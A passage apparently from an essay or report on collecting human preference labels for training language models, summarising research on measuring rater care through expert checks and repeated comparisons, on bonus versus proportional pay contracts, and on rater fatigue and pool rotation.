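Developers can also pay for careful work, if they can measure it. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a rater who judges some share of comparisons carefully and labels the rest by flipping a coin. The developer can check some of the labels against an expert's. But if a rater who is always careful agrees with the expert only 65% of the time, one who is careful 80% of the time will agree 62% of the time. Telling the two apart with a 5% chance of mistaking either for the other takes about 2,800 checks. Even a test that used the true preference probabilities would need 100 to 500 checks on three of the four real datasets the researchers examined.

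Liu and colleagues prefer to give raters some comparisons twice and check whether they make the same choice. If careful raters do so 95% of the time, raters who are careful on only 80% of comparisons will do so 86% of the time, and about 110 repeated comparisons are enough to tell the two groups apart. This advantage depends on careful raters being consistent. If they repeat only 68% of their choices, as people did in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the developer needs about 1,900 repeated comparisons.

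The researchers compare two ways of linking pay to the results: a fixed bonus for passing a threshold, and pay that rises in proportion to measured consistency. Under both, the developer loses something compared with an ideal world in which care is directly visible. Quadrupling the number of checks cuts that loss by slightly more than half under the bonus and by about three quarters under proportional pay. No other kind of contract shrinks the loss at a faster rate.

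These results apply to raters who choose how careful to be. Someone exhausted after six hours may not have that choice, and a bonus could encourage them to keep going. Paying for consistency also rewards shortcuts that the model leaves out. A rater who always picks the longer answer will make the same choices when shown the same pairs again and earn the full amount.

Rotation has a different drawback, because each rater who leaves ends a history of judgments on the anchor items, and each new one brings their own standards. Moving a tired rater to other work for a few weeks preserves that history. If people have to be replaced, changing a fifth of the pool each round keeps most of the history, and the newcomers can judge the anchors in their first week. During a complete changeover, having the old and new pools both label 1,000 fresh comparisons adds about $1,400 at the same rates.
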